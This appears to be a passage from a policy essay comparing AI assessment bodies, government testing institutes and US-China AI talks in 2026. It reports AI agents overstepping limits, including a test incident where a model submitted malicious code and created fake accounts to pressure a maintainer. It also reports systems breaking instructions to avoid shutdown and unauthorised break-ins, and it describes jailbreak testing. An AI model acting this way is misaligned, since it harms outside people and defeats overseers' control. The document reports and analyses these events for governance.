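Many people compare the new panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 to assess climate research. Governments have much more power over the IPCC's work than over the new panel's. They help define the questions, nominate authors and comment on drafts. They then meet to approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present who can reject wording that their chapters don't support.

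| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments' part in choosing experts** | Nominate advisers, not writers | Appoint all 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | Nominate authors; a bureau they elect selects them |
| **Governments' part in the text** | Technical comments through advisers | None | Comments on drafts; line-by-line approval of summaries |
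| **Last word** | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | Governments and authors together for summaries; authors for chapters |
| **Time between full reports** | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

The IPCC's procedure gives governments a sense of ownership. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, the scientists wanted to report an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted, and after long arguments the delegates settled on a weaker word, "discernible", which the oil exporters accepted. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol two years later, none of them could easily dismiss the finding as the opinion of activists.

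The same procedure can remove useful information. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut charts showing emissions from groups of richer and poorer countries from a summary, because some feared the charts would affect later negotiations over who should reduce emissions. Robert Stavins, a lead author, suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

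Approval also takes time, and talks can break down. In October 2026 the IPCC suspended talks in Addis Ababa after a week of deadlock over its next major report, according to Digital Journal's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026). Many of its nearly 200 member countries want that report in time for a UN climate summit in 2028. A delay of a few months would matter more in AI than in climate science, because governments could end up approving a summary of models that companies had already withdrawn.

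The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have at least a loose link to the new panel's administration and more say in nominations, but richer countries strongly opposed this. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Bengio pointed to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep governments out of the drafting.

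For AI, I think he is right about the summaries. Line-by-line approval works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any sentence on loss of control, and China any sentence on surveillance. But governments can have ownership of a report without controlling its answers. They could agree each year on a short list of questions for the panel and leave the writing to its members. A government that had asked how often AI agents escape their test environments would find it harder to ignore the answer.

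Governments can also share ownership of scientific findings without acting on them. At the July launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP said the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science and it hadn't worked. Governments approved the IPCC's summaries line by line and still let emissions rise.

### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Suppose AI begins to destroy a certain kind of job in January 2027. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI and employment take a year or two. It might then take up to a year for the next annual assessment to include their findings, and a law could take another two years. The law would come into force three to five years after the harm began, and would be based on evidence about models no longer in use.

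Speeding up the assessment shortens only one of these stages. The UN panel worked very fast, publishing its report on 1 July with figures that ran to May. Its summary described AI systems that broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. Later in July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel had identified the right kind of danger, but its best evidence was out of date within weeks.

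Descriptions of how AI can go wrong therefore stay useful longer than capability scores. If time horizons keep growing at the rate METR currently measures, a minister who reads an annual report just before the next one comes out could be reading about agents with a tenth of the current time horizon. An explanation of why a model might behave well only when it detects a test will probably still be useful to her.

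Short updates help, but Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Lighter scrutiny seems reasonable for a brief on a new kind of cyberattack, where a rough answer in March may be more useful than a careful one in December. It is less reasonable for a brief on how chatbots affect children, since a government that acts on a mistaken finding may take years to correct the policy.

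Governments can also make some decisions before the evidence arrives. At the launch, Bengio advised choosing policies that hold up whether progress stalls or accelerates. Compulsory incident reporting is a good candidate, because it imposes little burden if AI stalls and is badly needed if it doesn't. For more burdensome measures, a legislature could specify in advance which test result would bring a rule into force. The rule could then take effect the day an assessment reported that result, without a two-year debate first. The ministers in Seoul had planned something close to this with their thresholds.

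### Too much catastrophe, or too little?

Researchers who worry mainly about present harms have reason to complain about the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work.

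But catastrophe does not dominate what remains. The chapter on risks covers eight subjects, in five to eight pages each. Loss of control gets the most, at about eight pages, but manipulation and the effects of AI on human autonomy get about seven each. The contributors also disagree about extreme risk. Kapoor and Bommasani, who want governments to put more effort into resilience, are in the writing group, and their co-author Narayanan is a senior adviser, as are Hinton and Russell.

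The UN panel is open to the opposite complaint. It warns that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it lists loss of control beside bias and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user) as risks of the same general type. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will find that grouping absurd. Ressa's account of the drafting suggests a reason for it. She said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds build "toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Extreme risks are contested and have little direct evidence, so this method will tend to understate them if they are real. It would also protect readers from a false alarm. If the panel doesn't mention a risk, a minister should take that as a lack of agreement, not as a finding that the risk is small.

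### Company data and outside money

Both groups review published research, so they can't assess what companies don't publish. The UN panel acknowledges that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The panel's own report illustrates the problem. A long passage on cyberattacks, which cites Anthropic's announcement of the project among its sources, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* had reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The panel published weeks later and had little time to take this in, but its readers learned about the discoveries without the doubt about their practical significance.

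Oweke counted four panel members, out of 40, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel's published donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund.

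A panel without anyone from industry would know less about frontier models, so publishing such people's interests may be better than excluding them. The resolution obliges members to keep disclosing conflicts, and donors' contributions must be public, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the members' disclosures. At the February vote, Britain asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make those rules public. Oweke pointed out that the resolution didn't specify how the panel would set such rules.

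Bengio leads both assessments, which make no recommendations, but he also campaigns in his own name for licensing and urges researchers to leave frontier companies. He is open about this, and the other contributors limit his influence. Still, an official who opposes licensing might trust their findings more if their chair had taken no public side.

### Do governments need both?

The two assessments overlap less than their names suggest. The International AI Safety Report covers a few frontier risks in depth for the governments that nominate advisers, while the UN panel covers far more subjects for all 193 UN members. According to a figure the UN panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. For many of them, the UN panel's assessment may be the only one they feel is theirs.

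The European Union has a third body, a scientific panel under its AI Act. Its members can formally alert EU regulators to a dangerous general-purpose model, a legal function the other bodies lack. The panel first met in person on 23 November, the day of the Bridgetown summit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The main danger of duplication is that if the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* reach the same conclusion, a minister might count two independent confirmations when they are only partly independent. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report repeatedly and uses its term "evidence dilemma". But building on earlier work saved the panel a good deal of time, and it probably couldn't have finished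 by July otherwise.

### Citation and influence

People cite these reports, but the following examples don't show that any government did anything differently. Qiao and colleagues cite both reports in a single footnote. Guterres told governments in July that "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Velasco and colleagues, in a memo that Bengio co-wrote, listed the *International AI Safety Report* among the summits' early achievements.

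A government can cite the report without the report having much influence on the agreements it makes, as India shows. In a foreword to the February 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to prevent serious failures. His government hosted the New Delhi summit later that month, and the summit's declaration mentions neither.

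The case for influence is stronger in California. In June 2025, experts convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy that drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, and legislators used the experts' recommendations in writing SB 53. But the California report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the international report's writing group, and they might have given California much the same advice without the international report. Likewise, Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so his report's influence on the code is hard to separate from his own.

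Assessments may usually work by teaching the experts who write them, some of whom then advise governments. To write one, a few dozen experts have to read outside their specialities and argue with people they would otherwise avoid. An official who wants to use the *International AI Safety Report* might learn more from talking to one of its chapter leads for an hour than from reading the chapter.

A better test of the UN panel's influence will come in 2027. The two ambassadors who chair the next Global Dialogue must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. If governments there accept a subject they have resisted and cite the panel's findings as their reason, that would be much better evidence of its influence than another footnote.

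## Government institutes that test AI models

Government testing institutes employ scientists who can examine a new model before its public release and who tell ministers what they found. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel, by contrast, rely on published research. The institutes also work all year, so they keep the dialogue going between summits.

### How a test works

A test before release, known as pre-deployment testing, usually goes like this:

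1. The company and the institute sign an agreement, which no law obliges the company to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed by May 2026, when officials had also renegotiated the two older deals, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
2. The company lets the testers use a nearly finished version, normally over the internet and without handing over the weights. It may also switch off some safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't show what it knows.
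3. The testers run several kinds of test. They may ask questions with known answers, get the model to fix a failed laboratory procedure, or set it to break into a mock computer network. Another team looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with requests it should refuse.
4. The institute tells the company what it found, ideally early enough to fix problems before launch.
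5. The company summarises some of the results in the document it publishes with the model. The institute sometimes publishes its own account.
6. The company decides whether to release the model.

The institutes have had the clearest effect at the fourth step. In 2025 American testers got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and kept testing it after its release. They found two flaws that together could let an attacker take over the agent's session, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

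Neither the British nor the American institute can stop a release, but the US government has done so by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The same day, OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the administration had approved, but said this sort of process should not become "the long-term default".

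Trump's order on testing, signed that month, provided for a voluntary review of up to 30 days and ruled out turning it into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Conner (2026) nonetheless calls the outcome a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. By August, the companies also needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

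The American review covers only closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Excluding open models is odd, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which makes reviewing them less urgent.

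The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market, test it, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

### Britain's institute

Britain began this work before the Bletchley summit, setting up a taskforce with £100 million in spring 2023. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute, now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, several of them from leading AI companies. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, going by the figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

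Companies were slow at first to let the institute test their models. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley talks on testing, that OpenAI and Meta had not given it access to their next models. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

The institute published its main findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025:

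- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.
- One model completed expert-level hacking tasks, of a kind that normally takes a person ten years of experience.
- Testers found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests in every system they tried. For two models released six months apart, though, the time they needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

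In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Even so, ministers could use the result to see how far AI hacking ability had advanced without relying on the company that sells the model.

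The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. AISI kept working on loss of control, which some researchers had feared it would also drop. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

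### When the testers lost control of a test

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test at the British institute, AISI. The agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and an agent took such action in 10 of those runs. The security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened.

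In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others will install. It did no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

An institute that warns companies about weak containment should not have made the same mistake. But it published an account within a week and an investigation of why the model had behaved that way in October. It has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. It holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This view is compatible with both LeCun's emphasis on engineering and Bengio's on alignment.

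The incident also gave ministers better evidence than most planned tests do, because a report by their own scientists showed how often agents had overstepped in one setting. The rate of 10 in 122, about 8%, applies only to that challenge and those models, and is weak evidence of how agents behave in an office.

### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their results.

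In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing American models but was also told to assess foreign ones and to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. That September it published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The centre had an obvious interest in that result, but the DeepSeek models are open, so anyone can repeat the tests.

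Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* mentions an order from Trump to say "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. After that order, the centre was renamed a second time and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about this in August. The centre had also lost two directors since April, one of them dismissed within days of being hired, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally (ABC News). Critics fear that this will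 let officials soften findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Current name** | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| **Annual budget** | About $80 million | $10 million |
| **Permanent head in autumn 2026** | Yes | No |
| **Publishing results in autumn 2026** | Yes | No |
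| **Can stop a release** | No | No, though other parts of the government have restricted models |

The United States has most of the frontier developers but by far the smaller testing body. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A competent government tester can help a company by finding flaws at public expense and making the company's safety claims easier to believe.

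### The international network

At the Seoul summit, ten governments and the EU planned to link their institutes in a network. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The main practical work of the institutes' international network has been joint testing. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the testing method. Members first tested Meta's Llama 3.1, then two other models in ten languages, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. For a country like Kenya, which couldn't afford a large institute, taking part is a cheap way to learn how to test.

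The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the members needed nobody's permission to test them. The network does not give members access to unreleased closed models, so each institute has to arrange that with the companies itself, and most have much less to offer than Britain. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain now coordinates it.

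### The American block on British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The model is for cybersecurity and the life sciences and has relaxed safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had not tested it, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company said that only American organisations had access so far and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

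On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models released that week.

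It is unclear when the block began. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the first week of September, just as Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), and did not connect the decision with what the testers had found in July. The White House request is the likelier explanation, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

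The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the owners of power grids and banks need time to repair them. The July accident would have been another reason for caution, though the official quoted by Politico didn't mention it.

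Letting a government institute test a model is very different from releasing it. A British tester who finds a dangerous flaw can report it to the company, which helps American users too. Waiting for the American institute to test first means relying on a body that has an eighth of the funding of its British counterpart and no permanent head. If the Americans use all of the 30 days allowed before a launch, and the company launches on schedule, the British get no time to test the model before its release.

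Reports suggest that Britain missed the chance to test at least four models before release. The most important was Mythos 5.1. Five weeks before its launch, the institute had caught Mythos 5 creating fake accounts to pressure a stranger. The institute's staff probably knew more about that failure than anyone outside Anthropic, but they couldn't check whether Mythos 5.1 behaved the same way. They could at least study the other three models after release, when it was too late to change the launches.

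The administration dropped the block on 11 October, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this, and the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The news came from a Telegraph report. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

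It is hard to tell whether the block could return. Two days after the reversal, Conner listed as an open question whether the unpublished American testing framework forbids companies to share models with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

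The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had taken two models offline in June because of a government directive, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. Britain had no contract to enforce and no court to go to. Its 2024 memorandum with the United States on testing models together did not prevent the block.

### The summits' most lasting result?

Supporters of the summits often call the institutes their most lasting result, though Britain's taskforce was already at work before Bletchley and the summits did more to spread the idea abroad. The British institute has so far lasted under three prime ministers from two parties and still publishes tests of new models, which makes it a more lasting result than the thresholds governments planned in Seoul. The American centre has survived a change of president, but it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its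 research. If "lasting" means still doing the original job, the supporters' claim is much stronger for Britain than for the United States.

The most serious objection is that access is voluntary. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Such a law would work against a reluctant company but would help less if the White House objected, because a company caught between the two governments would probably obey Washington and sell in Britain later or not at all. Ritchie and colleagues accept that Britain lacks both America's influence over the industry and the EU's power over markets. A published agreement between the British and American governments, giving each institute a fixed number of days for testing, might therefore protect British access better than a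 law.

Testers also get too little time, and this will matter more as safeguards improve. In the British trends report, the effort needed to find a broad jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two models, to seven hours. Another 40-fold rise would bring it to 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. A team with five days might then find no jailbreak and report that the safeguards held, while a criminal could keep trying for months. Institutes can reduce the risk of misleading people by stating how many hours they spent testing and by continuing to test after release.

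The effect of depending on companies' goodwill is harder to measure. Like academics who rely on companies for access, testers may soften their criticism to keep it. The British institute's August incident report is evidence against this, since it named Mythos 5 and described what the model did, and Anthropic analyzed the failure itself. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, whether or not the report was the reason. Companies would have less opportunity to punish a critical report if they had agreed in advance which models to submit for testing.

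Institutes have good reason to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, but not the overall result of a test. American car-safety officials crash new cars into walls and publish how they performed, as ABC News points out, so buyers can compare cars. The British trends report mostly gives averages across models, and the American centre now publishes nothing. Once the company had fixed the worst flaws, an institute could publish a page on each model with details of what access its testers had, how long they tested, and whether they got past the safeguards.

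## Talks between American and Chinese scientists and officials

China is not a member of the network of testing institutes, so American and Chinese experts have had to meet elsewhere to discuss dangerous models. Scientists outside government have met regularly since 2023. Officials from the two governments held talks on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another round for 28 months.

### How the scientists' dialogues work

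Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Both now work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published the same month, gives advice to organisers of such meetings, based partly on research into Track 2 diplomacy. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises IDAIS.

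At meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a few dozen senior scientists, governance experts and company researchers talk in private for two to four days and then sign a public statement. At the Beijing meeting, they finished the statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second, according to IDAIS. Privacy makes it easier for participants to change their minds, and the statement gives officials something definite to accept or reject.

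| Meeting | Main worry | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Compulsory registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and a third of developers' AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that could cause a catastrophe | Five red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries unprepared for a severe incident | Incident reporting, joint contingency plans, and research on checking other states' safety claims |
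| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives the people controlling it | Stricter testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Testing before release, limits on who can use the most dangerous models, and sharing of information about threats |

Four of the 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), were based in China. Five months later in Beijing, 13 of the 24 signatories were, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Academics at Chinese state universities are unlikely to sign something their government strongly opposes, so their signatures gave Washington a rough idea of what the Chinese government would tolerate, but much less idea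 of what it would do.

According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed and taken part;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
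- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability, even if the system never uses it. That makes them easier to test before release, but a company can cross one just by training a better model. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview came close to the line on cyberattacks when it completed the British institute's simulated attack.

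The London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in both languages, contains no red lines. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for hacking ability. A model that reached one would have to be tested, its release might be delayed, and only verified users would get its most dangerous abilities. They wanted a legal agreement to require this, not just voluntary promises. The scientists had earlier asked that such systems not exist, so asking only for limits on who could use them was a large concession, though probably a realistic one.

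Signing a statement has not always changed what a signatory's company does. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, which puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines it sets. Zhipu also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but had still not published one 21 months after the Beijing meeting.

### Other unofficial talks and Chinese proposals

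Unofficial talks began before the scientists' dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Company staff can bring knowledge that most professors lack, but confidentiality limits how much of it they can share, especially with a foreign rival.

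Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025 and again on 18 and 19 May 2026 to agree on what safety research the world most needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result of the second meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as government testers from Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea and a Chinese state research academy. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US government.

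The Singapore Consensus rests on the idea that rivals can share much of their safety research while giving up little or no competitive advantage. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. The idea holds less well for some research. For example, a method for bringing out a model's full hacking ability helps attackers as well as safety testers. Ben Bucknall and colleagues, whose work the Consensus cites, examined this problem in 2025 and suggested that the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on were shared procedures and ways to verify each other's claims.

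In August 2025 Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, proposed in Time a modern equivalent of a hotline between top American and Chinese AI officials. It would carry alerts when a model crossed a safety threshold or behaved unexpectedly, and the countries would agree beforehand on how to respond. A month earlier Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

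China's government has put more effort into a different idea, a global AI cooperation organisation. It proposed the organisation in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Tse wanted to connect the two countries most likely to have the accident, which an organisation without the United States can't do.

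### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

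Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The commitment has no legal force, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

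When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The length of tasks AI could complete grew 16-fold between the Geneva talks and the next round, even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months.

That round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and, by Bessent's account, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

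Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make relations more durable than if they depended on the leaders' friendship alone.

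According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the November exchange separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but how far is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Negotiators would have to choose between the two in a written agreement. For example,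 some warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" decision would forbid that, while a rule about "major" actions probably would not.

### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The White House and Chinese texts on the Washington summit, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. Officials' statements before and after the summit differ more.

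| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **New York talks** | The US proposed incident alerts | The teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| **Name of the forum** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Agenda** | Risks and benefits; Bessent added testing before release, human authority and alerts | Risks and benefits |

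The Chinese statement on New York comes from the state news agency Xinhua and is the only sentence on AI in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's English text still calls it AI. The difference may be trivial, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond today's, so officials will need to say which models the channel covers.

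Trump and Xi also described China's views differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI alone and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI development should always remain under human control. Xi made no specific commitment, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the governments may enter the dialogue with different ideas of its purpose.

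### An alert channel without a trigger

Nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

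In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say whether the United States would have had to send an alert if the service had been Chinese. A rule covering every unauthorised entry could flood the channel with minor cases, but if only serious damage required an alert, it might come after China had begun to respond.

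The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not settle what they had to report until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. American and Chinese officials could begin with an equally narrow agreement on AI, such as to report any AI agent that its operators can't stop and that has entered another country's power, banking or military systems.

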